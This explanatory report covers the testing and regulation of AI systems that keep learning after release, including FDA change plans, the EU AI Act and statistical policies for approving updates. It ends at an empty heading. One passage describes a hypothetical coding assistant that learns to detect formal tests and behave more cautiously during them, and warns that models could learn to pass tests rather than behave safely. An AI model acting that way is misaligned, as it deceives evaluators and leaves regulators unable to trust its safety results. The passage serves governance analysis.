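# Testing the quality and verifiability of AI outputs in systems that keep learning after release

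## Systems that keep learning after release, and what can be tested about them

Most current artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the program's answers fit a body of examples. Usually a provider trains a model, tests it and releases it with the parameters fixed. Some providers later train the model again on field data, meaning records from real use of what people typed or measured, how they reacted to the output, and what happened afterwards. This retraining may make the system better or worse, and the test it passed before release no longer describes the version in use. Testing therefore has to measure the outputs of a system that keeps changing, and let a regulator, a hospital or a customer confirm the provider's measurements without taking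 them on trust.

### How often the parameters change

A locked model's parameters stay the same from one authorised version to the next. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s 2019 discussion paper on medical software, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. This definition fits language models less well, because a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently with identical parameters. For these systems, it is safer to check whether the parameters have changed than whether the answers have.

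In scheduled retraining, the provider gathers data, trains a new version, tests it, releases it and starts again. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts the cycle for deployed language models at weeks to months. Frequent batch updates follow the same steps much faster. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, can release a new version of its model as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. With updating after each interaction, the parameters change in response to a user accepting, rejecting or correcting an output. The term continuous learning covers the last two approaches but not scheduled retraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* judged in January 2026 that continuous learning had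 not yet arrived at scale in the most capable models. Research systems already do it. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes methods that adjust a model's parameters while it is still reading a long input.

The FDA paper splits adaptation into two stages: learning, which changes the algorithm using new data, and updating, which puts the changed version into use. Hours or weeks can pass between the two, and in that time someone can test the new version and reject it. If a system updates after each interaction, there is no time to reject a change before it reaches users.

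Memory and document retrieval do not change a model's parameters. When a chatbot recalls a user's name or quotes an uploaded file, software has added that text to the model's input along with the question. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the parameters. Text in the input also has no lasting effect on the model. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that a model can improve on an earlier answer while the user's feedback is in its input, but the improvement disappears when the feedback is removed.

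*Harness Continual Learning* (2026) describes a middle case, in which the model's parameters stay fixed but the system keeps revising the harness, the surrounding software that turns a raw request into the model's input. Because these revisions change the system's behaviour, locking the model does not guarantee a fixed product.

### Why providers want field data, and what retraining can damage

A coding model that finished training in January has no information about a software library that came out in March, and it repeats the same mistake however often a user corrects it. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) starts from the observation that a deployed system meets a stream of real tasks, but all of that experience goes unused. Simulated tasks are only a partial substitute, mainly because they lack real people. Jackson and colleagues say a programmer's computer is much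 easier to simulate than the programmer. Ordinary use also produces users' replies without extra work. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports that training on follow-up messages from real conversations improved instruction-following on standard benchmarks without harming other abilities.

Updating a model's parameters may also work better than adding to its input. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on an adversarial task and found that parameter updates carried over better to later scenarios and caused less forgetting, though one task is weak evidence for a general rule. Hospitals also have a local reason to update parameters, because models trained in one health system often do worse in another. *Leveraging clinical data across healthcare institutions for continual learning* (Amrollahi, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2022) attributes this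 to differences in patients, laboratory equipment and record-keeping. Retraining on local records is an obvious remedy.

The main technical drawback is forgetting. Training on new material degrades a model's earlier abilities because the same parameters carry both the old abilities and the new. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a very small language model on addition, then on reversing digits, then on sorting digits, then on a variant of addition. Accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned each new one. The forgetting vanished when they used replay, which meant having the model generate examples of the earlier tasks before each new one and adding these to the training. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that rehearsing old material in a larger language model raised retention of the first task after five later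 updates from 19.3% to 84.8%. Replay is limited by how much information a model can hold. Marek and colleagues found that a model already close to that limit cannot take in new material without losing some of the old.

Amrollahi and colleagues measured forgetting in a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, by training it on four hospital systems in turn. When they used replay and protected the parameters that mattered most to earlier hospitals, the share of alerts at the first hospital that were correct rose from 37% to 39%. With plain retraining, it ended at 31%, so training on patients from other hospitals would have made the model less accurate at the first.

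A model whose accuracy drops may still have the knowledge it seems to have lost. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites cases where a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored a lost ability. Whether the knowledge remains doesn't matter to someone relying on today's output, but it affects how expensive the repair will be for the provider. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that further learning could also gradually overwrite the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because that training is stored in the same parameters as everything else.

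### A hospital model, retrained monthly

A hypothetical model processes the records of patients on ordinary hospital wards. When it predicts that a patient is likely to deteriorate within the next 24 hours, it alerts staff and writes a short reason, such as a rising breathing rate with falling blood pressure. The provider retrains it each month on the hospital's latest records. Researchers have built similar prediction systems. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a deterioration score that the FDA has since cleared. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to predict sepsis.

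Scoring such a model requires ground truth, which is the correct answer or real outcome to compare with each output. Churpek and colleagues counted a patient as deteriorating if the patient died on the ward or moved to intensive care within 24 hours of a score. This definition is imperfect because a transfer may depend on a doctor's judgement and a free bed as well as on the patient's condition. Ground truth can be even harder to establish for a diagnosis. For pathology, where specialists often disagree, *High Time for Pathology AI* lists expert consensus, further laboratory tests and later outcomes as possible standards.

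The imaginary model starts with a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of deteriorating patients beforehand. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six warning scores on 362,926 hospital stays, of which 4.6% involved a deterioration. At that rate, a hospital with 10,000 stays a year sees 460 deteriorations, and the model would catch 414 and miss 46. Specificity is the share of stable patients for whom the model raises no alert. At a specificity of 83%, roughly what the study's counts imply for eCARTv5, the other 9,540 stays would produce about 1,600 false alarms, or about four for every correct alert. The hospital sees only about 38 deteriorations a month, so one extra miss lowers that month's measured sensitivity by more than two percentage points.

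A sensitivity of 90% is optimistic. At its moderate-risk setting, eCARTv5, the most accurate of the six overall, flagged 83.8% of the stays in which a patient deteriorated. When Edelson and colleagues counted individual scores instead of stays, its sensitivity was 52.2% and its specificity 97.2%. The software and wards were the same, but counting by stay credits the model for an alert at any point before the event, while counting by score checks whether each reading in the last 24 hours crossed the threshold. A reported "90% sensitivity" is of little use to a hospital unless the provider says which method it used.

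Each month the hospital compares the version in use, called the incumbent, with a retrained version that might replace it, called the candidate. The candidate must first pass a test called the update gate. For instance, it might have to catch at least as many deteriorating patients as the incumbent on records that neither version has trained on. Part of the evidence can come from shadow running, in which the candidate processes live records alongside the incumbent but nobody acts on the candidate's outputs. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a system in Britain's National Health Service that began this way, with its outputs hidden from radiologists and clinicians. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that live data have the real mix of cases and equipment, which old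 training data may lack. However, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that terms and reporting for such trials are inconsistent and that formal guidance is absent.

Retraining is partly a response to drift. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. A winter with many more elderly patients is data drift. If the hospital opens a new unit for patients it once sent to intensive care, the same vital signs lead to a different recorded outcome, which is concept drift. Because of drift, the incumbent's sensitivity can fall below 90% even if the model is locked.

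### Good outputs, checkable outputs and checkable claims

Output quality is how well outputs meet a stated standard. For the alerts, the measure might be sensitivity at an agreed false-alarm rate, or calibration, meaning that about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% deteriorate. For the written reason, it might be a senior nurse's rating.

Verifiability is separate from quality, and the word has two senses. An output is verifiable if someone can determine with reasonable effort whether it is correct, using a source, a test, a proof or a later outcome. A provider's claim about its system, such as "this month's version catches 90% of deteriorating patients", is verifiable if an outsider can check it from records or by repeating the test.

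An output that can be checked may still be bad, but checking it can reveal the problem. Hundreds of US hospitals have deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, whose alerts can be compared with what later happened to each patient. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a comparison at a large academic centre showed that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while alerting on 18% of all hospitalisations.

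A good output can also be impossible to check, often because it worked. Suppose the hospital model flags a patient, staff treat her, and she stays stable. The alert may have saved her, or she may never have been in danger, and her record looks the same in both cases. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* examines how treatment after an alert makes a failing model harder to detect. For example, of 100 patients on course to deteriorate, a model with 90% sensitivity flags 90. If treatment rescues half of those, 45 flagged patients and 10 unflagged ones deteriorate. Measured sensitivity is then 45 out of 55, or 82%, and the 45 rescued patients count as false alarms. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that a fall in a model's measured ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may indicate that using it helped.

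When a system learns from field data, treatment can distort its training as well as its score. Unless the provider corrects for this, next month's retraining will count those 45 patients as people who needed no alert. Shadow running helps only partly, because the candidate's outputs don't change anyone's care but the incumbent's alerts still do, and the candidate is scored on the same altered outcomes.

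The first difficulty in testing claims about a system is who does the checking. Edelson and colleagues report that the Epic Deterioration Index, the most widely available score of its kind, had never gone through formal vetting. In their records, it ranked patients by risk less accurately than the National Early Warning Score, which can be calculated without a computer. Their comparison is an outside check on Epic's product but not on eCARTv5, which performed best, because Edelson and Churpek helped develop eCARTv5.

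A claim can also be fully checkable but narrow. Liu and colleagues keep each update within the rounding error of a released model's parameters, so that rounding the updated parameters reproduces the released file. Comparing whole numbers confirms this for every parameter the method covers, and in two long runs the comparison found one mismatch among 1.4 billion parameters. They wanted to preserve the released file because benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to that exact file, and they regard losing this certification as the main drawback of learning in deployment. They do not claim that the old test results apply to the updated model, which behaves differently. An outsider could therefore use the check to confirm that the original is intact, but not to judge the quality of the updated model's answers.

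### A version, a procedure or a single output

A test of a changing system can address a version, the procedure that produces versions, or a single output.

Testing a version means scoring one fixed set of parameters on many cases, so the result applies to that version and to patients like those in the test. Churpek and colleagues ran the same model, eCARTv5, live in three health systems and found that its performance varied. The chance that it scored a reading taken before a deterioration higher than a reading with no deterioration afterward ranged from 82% to 87%. The hospital model's 90% likewise applies to its first month, and this limit is the basis for the argument that evaluations expire.

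Testing the procedure means examining the rules for choosing new data, retraining the model and passing the update gate. In its paper, the FDA proposed reviewing these rules in advance. One hypothetical example was an intensive-care alarm. If a retrained version cut false alarms and kept its sensitivity on independent data, the manufacturer could release it without a new review, but it would need one to market a version as predicting instability 15 minutes ahead, because the agreed tests did not cover prediction. A hospital needs to know how often the procedure lets a worse candidate through and how far quality could fall over many updates, and testing a single version cannot show either.

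Testing a single output means checking whether tonight's alert for this patient is right. Staff can compare the alert's written reason with the chart in about a minute. The forecast takes up to 24 hours to check, and treatment may make it impossible to check. Average performance is little help in judging a single alert, because a system with 90% sensitivity misses one in ten deteriorating patients without showing which ones.

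How often a system updates limits which of these tests can be used. If the model is locked, a test of that version can remain valid as long as drift stays small. If the model is retrained monthly, the result applies to the software in use for about four weeks. If it updates after each interaction, its parameters change again long before the 24-hour outcomes arrive, so a tester has to rely on tests of the procedure and checks of individual outputs.

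## What regulators require when an authorised system changes

A regulator usually authorises an AI product based on tests of one version. Once the provider retrains the ward model, the hospital is running a version the regulator has never seen, under an authorisation based on tests of the earlier one.

A regulator can forbid changes, examine every new version before release, or authorise the procedure for producing new versions, including the update gate, and let any version that passes the gate go into use. Which option is practical depends largely on how often the model changes. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days on applications for most devices that resemble one already on sale. A provider that retrained monthly and submitted every version would have built about three more before receiving a decision on the first. A company that released a version every five hours, Cursor's fastest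 pace, would submit more than 1,700 a year. A ban avoids these repeated reviews but leaves the hospital with a model that cannot adapt to drift.

Authorising the update procedure suits a system that learns often, but the regulator cannot know in advance whether the provider will follow it at each update or whether quality will be maintained. If only the provider can check these things, the regulator has to trust the provider. An outsider therefore needs to be able to check both, from records or by repeating the tests.

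This argument for verifiability applies even to small updates, because somebody has to establish that they are small. That is a reply to one objection, which is that a small update hardly weakens the original test and that US device rules already let manufacturers make minor changes without a new application. The distance the parameters have moved is a poor guide to how much the outputs have changed. Liu and colleagues changed a released model's answers with updates that stayed within its rounding error. The provider therefore has to compare outputs, and someone has to check the result.

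Regulators also accept many claims that they never check. Device makers keep manufacturing records, inspectors look at a sample, and regulators rely largely on the threat of penalties to keep the rest accurate. An outsider therefore needs to be able to repeat any test, but does not have to repeat them all. The provider must still keep each version and its test data. Even if the provider was honest, an inspector could not reconstruct what happened if every update overwrote the old version.

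A regulator might instead automate the examination by scoring every new version on a set of cases it keeps secret. That could work where correct answers are easy to obtain and rarely change. For the ward model, the regulator would need a steady supply of recent records and would still have to wait 24 hours for each new outcome.

### How an evaluation expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative applied this reasoning to general-purpose models in January 2026. Its example is an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests before release by refusing to write malware, giving only limited help with known vulnerabilities, and writing secure code by default. It then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason,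 so the model learns to refuse less. It may also learn to tell formal tests from ordinary use, and behave more cautiously when it detects a test. The test report no longer describes the system accurately, even though nobody has attacked it.

The Initiative compares the report's loss of value as the model learns to a half-life. It is also unclear what a version number or a published description of the model refers to, because after a million interactions there is no natural point at which a new version begins. When the model causes harm, investigators may be unable to tell whether the original training or the later learning was responsible. A single audit before release reveals little, so auditors would need continuing access to the training data, the update process and the current parameters.

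These scenarios are thought experiments, and the Initiative does not measure how quickly a deployed model's refusals would erode. That speed matters for policy because an annual retest would be enough if a test result stayed accurate for two years, but no schedule of outside tests could keep up if results became outdated in a week.

The Initiative suggests four remedies and acknowledges that none is fully developed:

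- **Drift bounds** would keep the model within a measurable distance of its evaluated state and trigger a new evaluation if it moved further. The difficulty is choosing a distance that tracks behaviour.
- **Update logging** would oblige providers to record in detail what the model learned in deployment, so that investigators could later trace how its behaviour changed. This helps only if the log is complete and someone outside the company can read it.
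- **Compartmentalisation** would separate the parts of a model that carry safety behaviour from the parts that learn. This would need a different design from that of current models.
- **Continuous certification** would replace a single approval with monitoring, giving regulators a real-time view of the model's behaviour.

When a model learns from every interaction, continuous tests also become training data, and the model may become better at passing tests than at behaving safely. A provider could exclude test conversations from training, but it would need a reliable way to identify them without revealing to the model that it was being tested.

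The Initiative sees more promise in checking a model's internal workings after each batch of updates. If researchers knew which 50 features produced refusals, they could confirm, without trying thousands of prompts, that those features had survived. But existing methods for finding these features assume a fixed model, and researchers have no mature way to track them as a model learns.

### Regimes that admit only locked models

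Civil aviation does not allow AI systems to learn in service. The 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers only models that finish training before approval and stay frozen afterwards. ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for AI in aircraft that the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have developed together, has the same restriction. An aircraft manufacturer can still train a better model on the ground, but must get it approved before it flies.

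UN Regulation No. 156, which applies in the EU and many countries outside it, requires vehicle manufacturers to assess before each software update whether it affects a function that the authorities have approved, such as braking or steering. If it does, the manufacturer may need to extend the vehicle's approval. A braking model that changed its own parameters on the road would be changing approved software without that assessment, although the regulation does not explicitly ban learning.

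Locking a system makes it very easy to check that the approved version is running. Vehicles under Regulation No. 156 can carry an identification number for their approved software, which an inspector can read through the car's diagnostic port and compare with the approval. A match does not show whether that version still works well despite drift. EASA partly addresses this by requiring applicants to define the conditions in which a model may operate and to monitor whether it stays within them.

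The EU's general law on AI mostly does not apply to these sectors. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended that law, provides for aviation and vehicle legislation to eventually include requirements that match the general ones. The general requirements include a rule for systems that continue to learn, so aviation law may come to include one too, although it would not have to allow such systems.

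### The FDA's change plans

US medical device law allows the third option, authorising a procedure. In December 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers with an approved change plan to make the changes in it without a further application. The FDA calls this a predetermined change control plan. The plan is optional, and FDA staff explained in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that manufacturers can still apply separately for each significant change. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the US market were locked.

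The FDA issued its current advice, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025, after an edition with the same title (2024) the previous December. The advice is not binding, but a manufacturer that obtains a plan must follow that plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarise the August edition in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, and they describe the same structure as the December edition. A plan has three parts.

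The description of modifications lists each planned change. For the ward model, an entry might be monthly retraining on the hospital's records to reduce false alarms while preserving sensitivity. The manufacturer must also specify how often updates will occur, whether software or a person will install them, and whether every customer will receive the same one. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

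The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data and how it will retrain, test and release the model. It specifies the statistical tests and pass marks in advance, and a table links every planned change to the methods that support it. Developers must not have access to the test data while building the model, and those data should generally come from different sites than the training data. Records from other hospitals can show whether a retrained version of the ward model works elsewhere, but local retraining is meant to improve results in one place, so the plan would probably need local test records as well.

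The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, including the risk of bias against some groups of patients. It also explains how the protocol's tests deal with those risks.

The protocol should compare each candidate with both the original device and the last modified version. Comparing it only with the last modified version would allow small losses to accumulate, a problem called bio-creep. If the ward model could lose one percentage point of sensitivity at every monthly update, its sensitivity could fall from 90% to 78% in a year. A candidate at 78% should fail if the same one-point limit also applies to the comparison with the original. In the FDA's intensive-care alarm example, the non-inferiority margin, meaning the largest loss of sensitivity allowed against the original device, appears only as "z%". Manufacturers propose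 the actual figure, and the FDA decides whether to accept it when it reviews the plan.

If a candidate fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and keep the current version in use. It may test the candidate again only if an investigation traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable if, say, a file was corrupt, but the exception also gives a manufacturer with a disappointing result a reason to look for such a cause, so an inspector would need the records of failed tests as well as the final pass.

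### What a plan can cover

Three kinds of change generally qualify. The manufacturer may improve measured performance by retraining on new data of the same type. It may extend the device to new sources of input, such as another make of scanner. It may also adapt the device for a group within the patient population it already serves. The device's intended use must stay the same, and its approved medical indications usually must too.

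In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a manufacturer of software that analyses photographs of skin lesions could add two smartphones without a new application because their cameras meet the plan's minimum specification. It would need a new application to use heat-sensing cameras or to sell the product directly to patients. In another case, a company retrains software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays so that it can also detect a collapsed lung. This change requires a new application, even though the new function is as accurate as the old one, because the plan did not mention it.

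In one case, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, a change listed in its plan, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. It needs a new application because the authorisation covers the method of producing evidence as well as the type of improvement, so a good result from another method does not count.

Most changes to a plan also need a new application. If a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, its device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order.

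### Automatic updates and their critics

The FDA uses "continuous learning" to mean updates that software installs without a human decision. By that definition, a system retrained every five hours would not count if an engineer approved each version. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, which it regards as more complex, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates can go. In the webinar, staff confirmed that the guidance applies to continuously learning devices and urged manufacturers to discuss automatic updates with the agency before applying.

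King & Spalding argues in *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) that this openness has little practical effect, because the manufacturer must carry out full design controls for every modification, including verification and validation of the entire device. A system that updates itself in clinical use could comply only if the manufacturer found a way to automate those checks, perhaps with additional software running alongside the model. A company could spend heavily developing an adaptive product and then fail to reach agreement with the FDA.

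The objection describes the burden accurately. Whether the burden is excessive depends on what would replace the tests. Dropping them would make the product easier to sell but would give the hospital no other reason to trust it.

Another weakness is that the manufacturer runs the tests and files the results in its own quality system, and the FDA does not review each update before release. If the manufacturer later applies for a change outside the plan, it must summarise its earlier updates, but the FDA does not intend to reassess whether they were adequate. Inspectors can examine the records, which the manufacturer must keep for the expected life of the device and for at least two years. Users should receive a description of each change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. The public summary should cover the planned changes, test methods and pass marks, excluding trade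 secrets. A hospital can therefore learn what the manufacturer promised to test and what it reported, but usually cannot repeat the tests.

US law also limits which version of a device can serve as a benchmark for new products. Many devices reach the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the new device must show equivalence to the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. This keeps unreviewed updates from becoming the benchmark for competitors. Once the FDA clears the updated device in a later application, that version can serve as a benchmark too.

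### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also allows for planned change but gives less detail about testing. Its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either stand-alone systems, such as software for recruitment or credit decisions, or safety components of products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. Before sale, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment to establish that it meets the requirements.

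Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. It exempts changes to systems that continue to learn if the provider determined those changes in advance and described them in its technical documentation. Recital 128, as reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, adds that the initial assessment must have covered those changes.

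The definition leaves the provider to judge whether an unplanned update affects compliance. If it does not, the update is not a substantial modification, but the provider has to test it to find out. The Act does not specify a comparison with the original version or a permitted loss of performance. Article 15 does require providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. If the ward model's instructions declared 90% sensitivity, a version at 85% would contradict them, regardless of the previous version's score. The declared level could therefore serve as a fixed reference point, although the Act does not present it as a test that updates must pass.

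Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. The ward model has this problem because patients whom staff rescue after an alert enter its training data as false alarms. A test that used the same records would not detect the problem.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify a substantial modification. Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance in use, and to evaluate whether the system still complies. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a model is retrained monthly, six months of logs may cover only six versions, too few to trace a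 slow decline over several years.

Who checks compliance depends on the product. An independent organisation called a notified body assesses many medical devices. For most stand-alone systems outside biometrics, the provider does its own assessment, so it can decide alone whether its description of future changes is good enough. Authorities can later demand the documentation and the training and test data. Under the EU's 2026 amendments, the AI Office generally supervises when one company or group builds both a general-purpose model and a system on top of it.

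None of these high-risk obligations applies yet. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that it moved the date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, is now 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The European Union said it postponed the dates because technical standards and national arrangements for assessment were late. It also gave the Commission the power to limit requirements that duplicate rules in product law, so the ward model's obligations could change again before 2028.

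The Act applies to systems already on the market before these dates only if their design later changes significantly, which its recitals equate with a substantial modification. A provider could therefore release a learning system early and stay outside the rules as long as retraining did not count as such a change. The provider would have a strong financial reason to classify its updates as minor, and an authority would find that classification hard to dispute without test records.

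### The UK's proposal for staged authorisation

In 2023, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the FDA and Health Canada jointly set out five guiding principles for change plans in *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices*. Under these principles, plans should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and designed for the product's whole life.

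A UK commission has since questioned whether manufacturers can plan changes far enough ahead. On 10 September 2026 the MHRA published the *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a set of recommendations to government. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission expects that identifying and assuring changes before a product reaches the market will become increasingly impractical. Performance depends on local data, staff and ways of working, which a manufacturer may not understand until hospitals use the product. The commission still wants the MHRA to be able to authorise changes in advance, but combined with staged authorisation.

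Under that pathway, a product would first go to healthcare organisations that could show they were ready to use AI safely. These organisations would apply additional risk controls and gather evidence towards full authorisation. For the ward model, two or three hospitals might use the first version and several retrained ones before wider release, so the regulator could observe the update procedure in use as well as read a description of it. Hospitals also hold the outcome records, so some of the evidence would come from outside the manufacturer. The weakness is that a hospital without analysts would depend on the manufacturer to interpret the hospital's results.

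The commission also recommends more regular performance reports, a process for manufacturers to report deterioration, and fines for breaking the law. Contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers would state which risk controls each side had agreed to. The recommendations have no legal force. The MHRA announced that a cross-government response would follow separately.

### Monitoring risk without approving each version

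In *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine*, a 2019 response in *Science* to the FDA's discussion paper, Boris Babic, Sara Gerke, Theodoros Evgeniou and Glenn Cohen argued that regulators had the wrong focus and should put continuous monitoring and risk management ahead of plans for future changes. They were concerned about data drift, concept drift and instability (a model treating two very similar patients differently). A locked model has all of these risks, so approving each version carefully or forbidding new ones does not remove them.

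This is the most serious challenge to the argument that systems need verifiable outputs because they change, since on this view the problems don't start with the update. The view is right that locking a system does not guarantee safety, and a regulator that checks only updates will miss drift between them. But monitoring still needs reliable records, so the proposal makes outside checks at least as important.

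Monitoring is also slow where serious events are rare. If the ward model's true sensitivity fell from 90% to 85%, staff would see about two more misses a month. Chance alone typically moves the monthly figure by about five percentage points, so one month's data could not reveal the fall. A full year's 460 cases would give a much clearer answer, but with monthly retraining they would come from 12 different versions. The hospital could judge whether the update procedure had worked on average, but might not be able to tell which version caused the fall. A test before release can use thousands of stored records and stop a bad candidate before it affects anyone, which is a good reason to keep the update gate alongside monitoring.

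The regimes differ most in who examines the evidence for an individual update, and when.

| Regime | Change allowed without new approval | Proof required | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (EASA) | No learning in service | Tests of the frozen model; defined operating conditions | Aviation authority, before approval |
| Road vehicles (UN Regulation No. 156) | Updates that leave approved functions unaffected | Assessment of each update; software identification | Approval authority; inspectors can read the identification number |
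| US medical devices with a change plan (FDA) | Listed changes made by the authorised method | Tests against the original and last versions; record of failures | FDA reviews the plan, then can inspect records; users see summaries |
| EU high-risk systems (AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028) | Changes determined in advance and covered by the initial assessment | Technical documentation, logs and monitoring data | Notified body for many medical devices; provider itself for most stand-alone systems; authorities on demand |
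| UK healthcare AI (commission's proposal) | Changes authorised in advance | Evidence from early sites; regular performance reports | MHRA and participating healthcare organisations |

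## Mathematical results on approving a long series of updates

An update gate can work well for one candidate and still fail when a provider uses it every month. The small losses it permits add up, and the chance of at least one wrong result grows with each use.

Bio-creep can happen even if every test result is correct. If the ward model's gate allows a loss of two percentage points of sensitivity at each update, ten updates can lower sensitivity from 90% to 70%, which triples the number of deteriorating patients the model misses each year from 46 to 138. Statisticians know the problem from drug trials, where a new drug sometimes only has to be nearly as good as the last one. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing adaptive medical AI, notes that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture this kind of decline because gradual degradation is not a reportable event.

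Wrong results accumulate even if the gate permits no loss. If a bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 bad candidates passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, give the general formula as 1 − (1 − η)^G, where η is the chance that each bad version passes and G is the number of proposals. The formula assumes that every proposal is bad and that the results are independent, so it overstates the risk for a competent provider. A provider that retrains monthly takes 20 months to make 20 proposals, but one that releases a version every five hours takes about four days.

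Comparing every candidate with the original version limits the total permitted loss, but some bad candidates will still pass by luck. A stricter test makes lucky passes rarer but does not stop permitted losses from adding up.

### Which earlier version to compare with

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) treats approval as a long series of statistical tests. The FDA had just proposed using change plans but had not specified what statistical rule a plan should use. The paper assumes that the manufacturer can propose any change, including a harmful one, partly because companies can profit from changing a product without improving it. For example, competitors find it hard to compare their products with a benchmark that keeps changing.

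Their acceptability rule sets a non-inferiority margin for sensitivity and another for specificity. A candidate is acceptable relative to a reference version if it loses no more than the margin on either measure and improves on at least one. With five-point margins and a reference ward model that has 90% sensitivity and 83% specificity, a candidate with 87% sensitivity and 86% specificity is acceptable. A candidate with 84% and 92% is unacceptable because it loses six points of sensitivity. One with 89% and 82% is also unacceptable because it is worse on both measures.

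Requiring each update to improve at least one measure does not prevent bio-creep. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next raises sensitivity by 1.25 and lowers specificity by 2.5. Sensitivity goes from 90% to 87.5% and then 88.75%, while specificity goes from 83% to 84.25% and then 81.75%. Each version is acceptable relative to the one before, but after two updates the model is worse than the original on both measures. The choice of which version to compare against therefore matters as much as the margin.

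Feng and colleagues compared three choices of reference for judging a new version: the last approved version, the first version, and every version approved so far. For the third choice, they defined a bad approval as approving a version that is unacceptable relative to at least one earlier approved version. The bad approval count is the expected number of bad approvals within a recent window, such as the last 15 rounds of proposals. Keeping this count low limits both bio-creep and lucky passes, because each new version is compared with all earlier approved ones and every lucky pass in the window is counted.

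### Spending and regaining an error budget

The policy keeps the count low with an error budget, a cap on the total chance of bad approvals in the window. In the simulations, the cap was 0.2 over a window of 15. Each test uses up a share of the budget equal to its chance of passing a bad candidate. If the budget were split evenly, that chance would be about 1.3% per test, compared with 5% under the simpler policies. When a test drops out of the window, its share returns to the budget.

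The length of the window is a compromise. With an infinite window, the policy never regains the budget it uses, so it eventually has almost none left for approving good updates. With a window of one round, it regains the budget immediately but gives little protection over the long run.

Comparing a candidate with many earlier versions does not use extra error budget. The policy makes the comparisons in order, from the oldest version to the newest, and stops at the first failure. A bad candidate can be approved only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail. The chance of a bad approval is therefore no higher than the error rate of a single test, however many versions came before. All the tests use data collected after the manufacturer proposed the candidate, so the candidate cannot have been trained on that data.

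A variant of the basic policy also returns budget whenever the manufacturer produces a version that is clearly better than the previous benchmark. It does not return budget for approval alone, because a manufacturer could then regain budget by switching back and forth between two versions that are acceptable relative to each other. In the simulations, this variant performed almost the same as the basic policy.

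### What the policies did in simulations

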